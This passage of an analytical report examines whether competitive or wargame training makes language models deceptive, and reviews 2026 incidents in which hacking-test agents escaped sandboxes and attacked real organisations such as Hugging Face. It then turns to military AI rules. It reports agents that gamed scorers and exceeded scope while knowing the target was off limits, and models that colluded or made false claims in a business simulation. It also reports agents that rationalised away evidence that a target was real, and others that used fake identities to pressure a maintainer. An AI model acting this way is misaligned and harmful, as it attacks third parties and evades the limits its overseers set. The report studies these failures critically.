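In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a non-military study, El and Zou trained two language models to win over an audience. The models, Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, have about 8 billion weights each. They wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social-media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 simulated people who each chose the one they preferred.

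The simpler training method fine-tuned the model on the winning version. The other, called text feedback, also trained it to predict what the audience thought of both versions. GPT-4o then looked for falsehoods and other harmful content in messages about items the models had not trained on. The table gives the percentage of messages GPT-4o flagged before training and after text feedback.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
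|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.27 (+39.6%) | 2.28 | 2.60 (+14.0%) |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 7.23 (+26.8%) | 5.08 | 6.41 (+26.2%) |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.69 | 29.87 (+11.9%) | 23.02 | 24.97 (+8.5%) |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 (+16.3%) | 0.98 | 1.37 (+39.8%) |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 (+188.6%) | 7.78 | 5.53 (−28.9%) |

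The 188.6% rise looks large because so few of Qwen's posts contained disinformation before the training. Across the 1,024 news articles in the test, the number of such posts rose from about 17 to about 49. Llama's fell from about 80 to about 57, so Llama still produced more of them than Qwen after the same training.

Some of the falsehoods were small. An article about a bombing in Pakistan reported at least 78 deaths, and one trained model's post put the number at 80. The models had instructions to stay truthful, but they were trained on the votes of an audience that didn't check the facts. The training therefore had the same gap as a simulator in which Red believes every public announcement and lying is never penalised.

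The gains from this training were modest. Qwen's posts won about 57.5% of contests against those of its untrained version, where 50% would mean no gain. Real people preferred Llama's sales pitches to those of its untrained version in 520 of 925 comparisons.

El and Zou then repeated the experiments with an audience described only by facts such as age, education and income. Harmful content rose in 13 of 20 comparisons, down from 18 with the first audience. Populist rhetoric and misrepresentation in sales rose again, while the other measures were mixed.

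Some of these changes may be noise. The untrained Qwen model's disinformation rate was 1.66% in the first set of experiments and 2.70% in the second, although the change of audience should not affect how accurate its posts are. A change of half a point in sales misrepresentation therefore means little. The rise in Qwen's social-media disinformation after text feedback is less likely to be noise, because the rate reached 4.79% with both audiences.

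The experiment compares models trained to compete only with models given no extra training. A useful control would be a model fine-tuned on versions picked at random instead of the audience's favourites. If disinformation rose as much in that model, the cause would be the extra training rather than the competition.

The models were tested only on the tasks they were trained on, although the paper's subtitle calls the result emergent misalignment. Qwen learned to win readers and was then tested on posts written for that purpose. The results are evidence that competition can produce dishonesty as a side effect, but they don't show that a model trained to sell headphones becomes less honest when summarising a report.

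### What models take away from games

Self-play can improve a language model's abilities well outside the game. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models against themselves on noughts and crosses, three-card Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. The same model played both sides, with a prompt specifying its side, and the only result that counted was a win, a loss or a draw.

The researchers then gave the models eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had not been trained to follow instructions, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model reached 39.7%, so the model seems to have learned something from competing that the copy did not learn from imitation. Liu, Yu and colleagues found examples of the models using habits from the games in mathematics, such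 as working through cases one by one and calculating expected values.

The gain was much smaller, at 2 percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. Part of the larger gains may therefore come from learning to set out an answer properly, which this model could already do.

None of the eight tests measures honesty, even though good play in Kuhn poker requires bluffing. At equilibrium, the second player bets with the worst card a third of the time after the first player checks. The models may have learned to bluff while they learned to calculate, and a higher mathematics score doesn't show whether they became less truthful with users. The code is public, so anyone could repeat the training and test the models' honesty before and after.

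*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing the hypothesis. Its models learned through reinforcement learning to play hidden-role games, in which a secret minority tries to mislead the majority. After the training, the models more often framed players they knew to be innocent. They also told fewer outright lies but concealed or equivocated more on AI-LieDar, a test that uses conversations in which telling the truth conflicts with the model's goal.

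Whether that shift makes a model more dangerous depends on what the model is used for. A commander might catch a false number by checking it, but would find it harder to notice that a report had left out an important warning. Still, the result doesn't amount to a general rise in lying.

Models on the majority side kept their improvement when they played an opponent they had not met in training, but those on the hidden side won 37.5% of their games against it both before and after training. The models therefore became no better at deceiving a new opponent, yet they handled the truth differently in a test outside the games. If both results hold up, useful skills and unwanted dispositions can transfer separately, and engineers can't rule out a change in honesty by showing that the skill did not transfer.

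The models all came from one family and trained against only one opponent. Language models also judged part of the behaviour. To show that the deception rewarded in the games caused the shift, researchers would have to compare these models with copies trained for as long on cooperative games.

Training against an opponent can also make a model safer. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, used self-play to make models resist requests for harmful help. One model alternated between an attacker, which looked for requests that would get past its safeguards, and a defender, which had to answer safely without refusing harmless questions. The researchers tested the method on five models and report safety gains across 14 benchmarks. In models that already had safety training, it cut the success rate of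 attacks by 95% in the best case.

The same weights learned to attack and still became safer as the defender. This counts against the idea that training a model to defeat an opponent is enough to corrupt it. The defender's reward depended on giving safe answers, whereas the reward in El and Zou's experiments depended on winning over readers, regardless of the truth. The behaviour being rewarded seems to matter more than whether there is an opponent.

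People can also take a method that produces deception in a game and use it to deceive elsewhere. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) argue in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* that techniques for winning a player's trust in a game would work in fraud or disinformation. They rely on a review of 18 papers about deceptive algorithms in games. Their argument is a reason to be careful about publishing such techniques, but it doesn't show that a model trained to deceive in a game will deceive elsewhere without being directed to.

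### Misconduct without training to compete

Models also misbehave in competitive settings without having been trained to compete there. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation run by Andon Labs, AI agents, usually four, each manage a vending-machine business at the same location for a simulated year. Each starts with $500 and tries to maximise its profit. The agents buy stock, set prices and email each other. Their instructions were to run the business profitably, and neither encouraged nor prohibited deception.

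*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails from 20 of these simulated years, involving 13 models. It classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude, and found some in every simulation. In one email, Claude Opus 4.6 asked a rival run by Gemini 3 Pro to join other operators in charging $2.50 for snacks and $3 for water. Repeating the classification with judge models from two other companies gave rates of 11.5% and 10.4%.

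Much of this may not have been deliberate. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false factual claims, many about payments the sender said it had made. The researchers had summaries of the sender's reasoning for 218 of the misaligned emails, and found a clear intention to mislead, collude or threaten in only 33. They found no such clear intention behind the 131 false factual claims that had a summary. However, the summaries may leave things out, and in another 69 emails that looked acceptable, the reasoning showed that the sender was knowingly misrepresenting something.

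Carelessness explains some of the false claims. All 137 false claims about payments contradicted a bank record that the sender could have consulted, but in 73% of those cases the sender had looked at the record within the previous simulated day.

An agent was also more likely to send a competitor a misaligned email after receiving one from that competitor, with odds 1.65 times as high. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout, so it was responding to the text in its context. Engineers who compare a model before and after wargame training therefore need to give both copies the same incoming messages. Otherwise, if the trained copy faces a more dishonest Red, training may seem to have corrupted it when it is only responding to Red's dishonesty.

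The study doesn't show that competition caused the misconduct. Li, Acquisti and colleagues compared simulations with and without competitors, but only on business outcomes such as survival and profit, which averaged $1,447 with competitors and $3,076 without. They didn't compare misconduct, so an agent with no competitors might have made as many false claims to its suppliers.

*Four Bridges* (2026) tests deception more directly, using a new game designed to bring it out. It reports that every model tested deceived other players without being told to, at an average rate of 73%. *Four Bridges* speculates that models acquire this disposition in training and would show it wherever the incentives are similar. That may be right, but the rate depended heavily on the model, ranging from 6% to 100% under the same rules. In Vending-Bench Arena, too, the share of misaligned emails varied by model, from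 3.5% to 38.1%.

These differences are larger than most of the changes training produced in *Moloch's Bargain*. An army that bought a new model and trained it on wargames could easily blame the wargames for behaviour the model already had.

### How far this applies to military training

The experiments that changed a model's weights used code, advice, advertising, campaign messages, puzzles and civilian games. None trained a model on a military scenario and then tested it in another job, so their results apply to wargame training only by analogy.

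When a language model trains as Red and later advises Blue, clearly labelling its training role may reduce the risk that bad behaviour carries over, without removing it. Betley's security class and the attacker-defender experiment suggest that such a label can keep bad behaviour from spreading beyond that role. But in the hidden-role games, each model was also told which side it was on, and the models still became more evasive in conversations outside the games.

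Wargame training could make matters worse because a model playing Red would write threat assessments, orders and messages to the other side, which look much like the documents it would later write as an adviser. If Li, Dai and colleagues are right that behaviour spreads more to tasks closer to the training, any spread should be strongest in that advisory work. They measure closeness using the model as it was before the training in question, so engineers could estimate before any wargame training which staff tasks are most exposed. That estimate would not be enough on its own, because the researchers have tested the method only on models that learned by imitation.

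Aggression is the least studied part of the hypothesis. The trained models became more evasive, more populist or less accurate, but those changes don't show whether a model recommends force more readily. Jensen and colleagues have published thousands of crisis questions with a nuclear option. A developer could ask a model these questions before and after wargame training, and also ask a control model, without writing a new test.

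The small size of the effects in *Moloch's Bargain* shouldn't reassure an army much. The same rise in false military reports, from 1.66% to 4.79%, would add about 313 to every 10,000 reports, and even one, about a bridge for example, could matter. On the other hand, a model trained in a simulator that penalises false reports to its own side might become more accurate.

It is also unclear how easily engineers could undo the damage. The result in which 40 good examples seemed to cure a model of risky financial advice was misleading. Starace and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to misbehave when they saw a certain trigger. Standard safety training failed to remove the habit, and one method taught the models to hide it better. The researchers had taught this deception deliberately, so the result may not apply to a habit that a model picks up by accident. But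 an army that discovered such a habit after wargame training would be safer returning to a copy of the model saved before that training than trying to repair the new one.

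## Simulated attacks that reached real systems in 2026

Researchers kept control of the experiments on how training changes a model, but in 2026, AI agents given the task of attacking practice computers went on to attack real ones, which nobody had planned. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) all reported cases from tests of hacking skill. No armed force took part, but the cases matter here because anyone who trains attacking software in a simulation relies on the attack staying inside it.

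### The practice network and its boundary

Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises. The organisers set up a practice network and hide a piece of secret text, the flag, on one of its machines. The agent has to break into that machine, find the flag and submit it. A scorer, usually automatic, checks the answer.

The exercise also needs a boundary. It can combine a technical barrier, such as a sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment with no route to the internet), with an instruction that names the machines the agent may attack. Suppose Blue has an agent attack a copy of Red's railway network, and somebody has forgotten to unplug a cable to the real one. If Blue told the agent that everything within reach was simulated, an agent that stops the real trains has done what Blue asked, and the fault lies in the boundary. If Blue listed the permitted machines and the agent breaks through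 a firewall to reach others, the firewall was too weak, but the agent also had reason to know that those machines were off limits.

Testers usually switch off some safeguards for these exercises. AI companies sell their models with classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, and these would prevent testers from measuring how well a model can hack. The results therefore describe models with fewer safeguards than the ones the public uses. An armed force that wanted an attacking agent would presumably ask for the same safeguards to be removed.

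### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, the agent must reach a flag through one specified software weakness. The agents worked in separate sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could all fetch software from the same internal server. OpenAI had turned off its classifiers, and the agents lacked the standing instructions and automatic reviewer included in its products.

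Some of the tasks were probably impossible. The full set includes 198 tasks (22%) that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to score.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the shared server as a message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. The agents left more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells.

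The agents got onto the internet through previously unknown flaws in the shared server. They then ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's working servers, gained administrator-level access to a group of its machines and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

METR concluded that the hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, in the hope of deceiving it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could have submitted correct answers without hacking anything. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts to see whether they had used the specified weakness. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

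OpenAI puts more weight on a search for ready-made solutions. The two explanations overlap, since most of the agents METR sampled showed an interest in both. Under either explanation, this was specification gaming that reached another party's computers.

The sandbox was faulty, but many of the agents also knew they had left the exercise. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. METR found only a handful that considered alerting a human, and none tried to.

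The agents did observe some limits. One that had gained access to an email account asked the others whether it could write to a researcher for permission to see a dataset. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering, meaning manipulation of a person to gain access, and the first complied. Their restraint was very uneven, however, since at the time they were using a computer they had broken into.

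METR's findings have weaknesses. Its team spent six days at OpenAI's offices and looked almost entirely at events from 7 to 13 July, a restriction that Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes. Because the transcripts were so long, AI agents did most of the reading. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and METR warns that this may have made its picture of the attackers too charitable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions except where it states otherwise. METR's count of the agents and its finding that many recognised the boundary seem well supported. Its breakdown of their motives is less certain because it didn't have time to check those classifications carefully.

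Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the shared server as a message board, and the on-call team advised that the run could continue. A week later, the agents' activity took the server down. OpenAI rebuilt it, fixed the flaw it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. It did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

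### Claude and the open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations, three in total.

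The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing contractor had left the connection open from the start. Anthropic had switched off its usual classifiers and monitoring, though the models still had their safety training. An agent told that it is in a simulation has good reason to treat a real company as part of the exercise, at least at first.

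The three models involved reacted differently when evidence to the contrary appeared.

| Model | What it reached | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One company's credentials and several hundred rows of its data, over four runs | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran malicious software it had published | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then talked itself out of it |
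| An internal research model | One company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Mythos 5 had reasoned early on that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then took the date on the machines, 2026, as evidence that somebody had staged the whole environment, and it interpreted each new sign that the environment was real as part of the exercise. This was the opposite of the mistake feared in November 1983, when Soviet officers might have taken an exercise for a real attack.

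Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. That is fair for the research model and partly fair for Mythos 5, although Anthropic says the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour. It is much harder to accept for Opus 4.7, which recognised a real system in all four of its runs and carried on, though in two of them it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. By contrast, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that its own models' actions were misaligned with their tasks.

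Anthropic also sees some reason for optimism because its newest model was the one that stopped, but it cautions that three incidents with different targets are not a controlled comparison.

### AISI's tests on the live internet

AISI tests models for governments and the public. It gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The agents had to break into three connected practice networks and retrieve a flag. According to OpenAI's account, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of scope. AISI had disabled the models' cyber classifiers.

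In 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Judging which model is more likely to act this way would also require knowing how many runs each had.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, according to an AISI passage quoted in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026). The maintainer refused. AISI reports in its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), that the attempts failed and caused no harm it knows of.

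Out-Law, a law firm's news service, reports that AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. That makes some of the 19 actions ambiguous, since an agent with permission to download tools could misjudge what else it was allowed to do. The lack of explicit limits is a poor excuse for deceiving the maintainer, because the prompt had named the networks to attack and a volunteer's software project wasn't among them.

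GPT-6 Astra, which replaced GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI's flagship model, has shown similar behaviour in simulations. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites independent tests described in OpenAI's documentation for the model. In these tests, Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated supply-chain attacks, which insert malicious code into software that other people install.

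These tests contrast with OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, which presents Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket quotes OpenAI's result that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Socket sells software security, so it has an interest in alarming its readers, but the contrast it draws is real.

Both findings could be right, because they come from different tests and a model that respects one kind of limit may ignore another. Comparisons between models can also mislead if they count only completed attacks, because that combines willingness with skill. For example, if two models each attempted an attack in 40% of runs, but one succeeded in three quarters of its attempts and the other in one quarter, they would complete attacks in 30% and 10% of runs. Completed attacks are what matter to the target, but a comparison of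 willingness has to count failed attempts too.

### What an exercise boundary can and can't do

A clear instruction about scope is easy to write, and Anthropic thinks one would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Such an instruction would mainly help an agent that is confused about where it is. It helped much less with the OpenAI agents that wrote down that Hugging Face was out of scope and attacked it anyway.

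Telling an agent that everything is simulated can make matters worse by giving it a reason to dismiss evidence that a target is real. This would be a particular problem in military exercises that deliberately mix real and simulated elements, such as the American experiment of July 2021, in which real military assets responded to simulated threats. An agent in such an exercise would need to know which systems are real, and it would be sensible to require it to stop and ask whenever it wasn't sure.

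Technical isolation doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, but OpenAI's sandbox failed at the one service that every agent could reach. OpenAI now plans several independent barriers, so that a single flaw is not enough to break the isolation. It also says that its new system for monitoring the agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI designed the system after learning what to look for.

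Restoring the ordinary safeguards may help too. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its product's standing instructions and software could cut the tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of its earlier level. An army running thousands of agents at once couldn't rely on that alone, because one agent can lead many others into a system. This happened at Hugging Face, where one agent found a way in and posted it, and hundreds of others followed.

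The most dependable limit is on what the agent can do at all, and these agents could write and run any program they liked.

### Whether attack training was the cause

The cases show that attacks begun in an exercise can reach real people, but not that training agents to attack caused this. All the agents had been asked to hack something, so they were extending an assigned attack, whereas the transfer hypothesis concerns attacks that appear in unrelated work.

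An earlier episode at OpenAI comes closer to that. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on online files it couldn't reach, and it tried to break through the shared server to get them. Nobody had asked it to attack anything. But the task was impossible by legitimate means, and an agent with no attack training might have tried the same thing.

OpenAI searched its training records for the origins of the behaviour and found that it had rewarded rule-breaking in ordinary tasks. One agent, told to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Another took control of its machine to change the time shown on a social-media post. Such out-of-bounds probing became more common over part of one training run. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate.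 The company believes that the improvised message boards grew out of practice with an official tool for teamwork. Some of the training took place while agents could already use the shared server to exchange notes and reach the internet.

This evidence points more to rewarded cheating than to combat with an opponent, and it fits the Anthropic experiment in which a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to misbehave more widely. But it is still only a correlation, because OpenAI reports no comparison with a copy of the model trained for as long without those rewards, or without any hacking tasks.

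None of the other investigations isolated a cause in training either. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose, and its team couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. AISI listed five factors that may have contributed, including the disabled safeguards, but didn't show how much any of them mattered. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and ran no controlled comparison.

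METR has recorded 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. They could then give the broken spreadsheet task to copies of a model with and without attack training, and count how often each tried to break into the server.

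## Rules inside defence ministries and in contracts with AI developers

An army could use METR's comparison to find out whether attack training had changed a model. No public American rule seems to require such a test before a model trained in wargames advises a real military staff. Officials wrote the existing rules for weapons, software or simulators, and a plan that an agent learned in a game can comply with all of them without anyone asking where it came from.

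### From the training run to the order

Suppose a contractor's agent learns Plan B, the counter-attack that also destroys Red's early-warning radar. The army uses the agent in officers' exercises for a year, likes it, and installs it on the staff's computers. In a real crisis, the agent ranks Plan B first, a language model generates an explanation, and the commander orders the attack.

The training stage falls mainly under rules on software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Teams that use AI to write or test military software must record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, and a person must approve AI-written changes to safety-critical functions. These rules work for code because a reviewer can find a faulty line, but no line contains Plan B, which the agent learned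 from its rewards. An investigator tracing the plan to its cause would need the reward, the simulator version and the opponents the agent trained against. MeriTalk mentions none of these among the required records.

For the exercises, an official accredits the simulator, which covers the engine's results but not the behaviour an agent learns in it. Another official must then authorise the agent to run on the staff's network, based on whether the software could leak secrets or let in an intruder. An agent that recommends bombing the radar can easily pass this security check.

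The commander is responsible for the order, whatever advice came with it. But the commander may also be the first person in the chain whose job includes asking what the radar is for, and may have only minutes to do so. If the attack goes wrong, everyone who handled the agent earlier can show that they followed the rules.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The strictest American rules apply to weapons that can act with little human involvement. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. Both kinds must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This doesn't require a person to approve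 every shot, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development starts and again before troops receive them, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive this review for an urgent military need. Engineers must show that each weapon works in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. If machine learning later changes how the weapon operates, they must test it again.

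The department first issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The 2023 revision expanded it from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart for officials and a working group to help them. Breaking Defense found that the revision added no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

The directive doesn't apply to simulators or to AI that ranks plans for a commander, because neither fires weapons. It also excludes cyber capabilities, so an army wouldn't need this review to deploy hacking agents like those that broke into Hugging Face.

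The boundary is harder to draw when software proposes individual targets and an officer approves each one in a few seconds. The weapon that strikes them counts as semi-autonomous because a person selected the targets, although the software did most of the selecting. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would treat the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would bring the most consequential advice under review, but it could also cover weather forecasts and fuel tables, which feed into decisions to fire too. A narrower test would cover only software that picks out particular people, places or objects to attack. It would exempt fuel tables but still require a review of Plan B, because that plan names the radar.

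President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, and a review every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version seems to have become public by late November. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, suggests that the update could radically change the American approach. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* calls for a more modest change, tighter definitions, because people routinely use "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" interchangeably.

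In April, without an announcement, the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on choosing targets, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. A chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas at present a human initiates them. The doctrine also contains a warning against relying too much on AI output without human control, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same report. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. Both accounts can be true, since the chapter concerns future systems and the official was describing current ones.

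### The January 2026 strategy and Agent Network

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarises them as a plan to work at "wartime speed". The department's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) sets out seven priority projects. One, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

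Directive 3000.09 covers only part of that range. It applies to a weapon that attacks without a person choosing the target, but not to an agent that drafts a campaign plan. If Agent Network uses the same agents for both, nobody has to review them until they are to be used in weapons, and by then the staff may have relied on their plans for months. The strategy also includes Ender's Foundry, so the department is building simulators in which such agents could train while it builds the agents themselves.

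In the strategy, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth asks for the latest commercial models to reach the department within 30 days of their public release. He also says that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI, and he set up a board that can waive requirements not set by law. According to AFCEA's summary of the standard for the seven projects, each has a single accountable leader and an aggressive timeline, and failure is supposed to speed up learning.

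Learning from failure works well when the failure is visible, as when a drone crashes on a test range. Bad advice may leave no such evidence. If Blue destroys the radar and Red happens not to respond with nuclear weapons, the staff may record Plan B as a success and use the agent again.

Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, is confident that the technology works. In testimony to a House committee in May, Stanley (2026) cited Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, and said the remaining question was how to extend AI-enabled warfare to more than three million users. In June he announced tools for battle management and targeting and promised to keep human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision". Neither the promise nor the testimony includes a measure of how often officers reject the software's advice, which would help outsiders judge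 how much humans contribute to the decisions.

The department has issued a memorandum to speed up the approval of defences against drones. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a reprint of the official release, reports that approving officials must treat delay as an operational risk and should reuse relevant earlier approvals and test data. An official who refuses a request must give written reasons to a central task force, and one who takes more than 30 days can expect the applicant to notify the defence secretary's office. These rules make sense at a base that drones may soon attack, but they also make it more trouble for an official to refuse a request than to approve it. The same rules for AI advisers would make it easy to approve a doubtful model.

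Fewer people may be available to run the tests. In 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts that removed about half the staff of the Pentagon's office for operational testing, which independently checks whether equipment works in the hands of troops. The Arms Control Association reports that the department's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds.

### What Congress has required and may add

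Congress sets rules for the US defence department in a yearly defence authorisation act. The act for fiscal year 2025 requires annual reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for 2026 ordered the department to set up a team to develop a common way of assessing AI models.

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to go much further in the act for 2027. Its bill, finished in June, would write the directive's review process into law, so a defence secretary could no longer drop it by issuing a new directive. Systems would need a way for operators to intervene, a fail-safe that returns control to people, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The testing office that faces the budget cut would have to confirm that the systems work against adaptive adversaries. The bill would also ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate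 a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out a ban on AI choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

The committee would also create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be the most useful provision for software that learns in wargames, provided the department includes incidents from exercises. Staff about to install an agent would want to know if it had proposed a false withdrawal in an exercise, even though nobody was harmed.

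The bill may never become law. *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. The Senate failed to open debate on the committee's bill that month and hadn't returned to it by mid-November. Staff from both chambers were still negotiating in late November, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. If they don't finish before 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the next Congress, with Democratic majorities, starts again.

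### Britain, NATO and the European Union

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, dates from November 2024 and applies to AI throughout defence, from research to operations, including systems that advise commanders as well as weapons. Each major part of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks and refer the more serious ones upwards. Blue's agent would need such an assessment long before it reached the commander. The team would catch Plan B only if someone thought to ask what the agent had learned to ignore. Outsiders can seldom see the results of these assessments.

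NATO adopted six principles for responsible military AI in 2021: lawfulness, accountability, explainability, reliability, governability and the reduction of bias. Governability is the most relevant to the transfer problem, because it means being able to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. But an officer would have no reason to switch off an AI adviser whose slanted summaries look normal.

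The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, even if a private company supplies them. An army's own use falls under the member states' rules instead. If the contractor adapts Blue's agent to plan evacuations for a civilian flood agency, the Act covers that use, even though the agent was trained in a wargame.

| Rules | Would they cover an adviser that fires nothing? | How far do they bind? |
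|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | No | Binding inside the department |
| UK JSP 936 | Yes | Binding inside the ministry |
| NATO principles | Yes | Members apply them through their own rules |
| EU AI Act | Not if the use is exclusively military | Binding law for the uses it covers |

### Whether a human will notice bad advice

All the military rules depend on a person recognising a bad recommendation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some received advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI.

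The effect depended on how much people knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A one-day course for officers could therefore make matters worse by leading those who distrusted AI to rely on it too much. The participants were members of the public looking at pictures with no lives at stake, so the results are better evidence of how the bias varies with knowledge than of how often a commander would make the same mistake.

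*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured how people respond when a computer aid fails to raise an alarm. Participants monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with an aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid missed an event, people using it responded correctly about 59% of the time. People without an aid responded correctly about 97% of the time, because they had been watching the instruments themselves.

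It doesn't follow that officers should overrule software more often. Suppose Blue's adviser is right in 90% of cases. The commander overrules bad advice with probability c and good advice with probability f, and for simplicity overruling bad advice always leads to the right decision. The share of right decisions is

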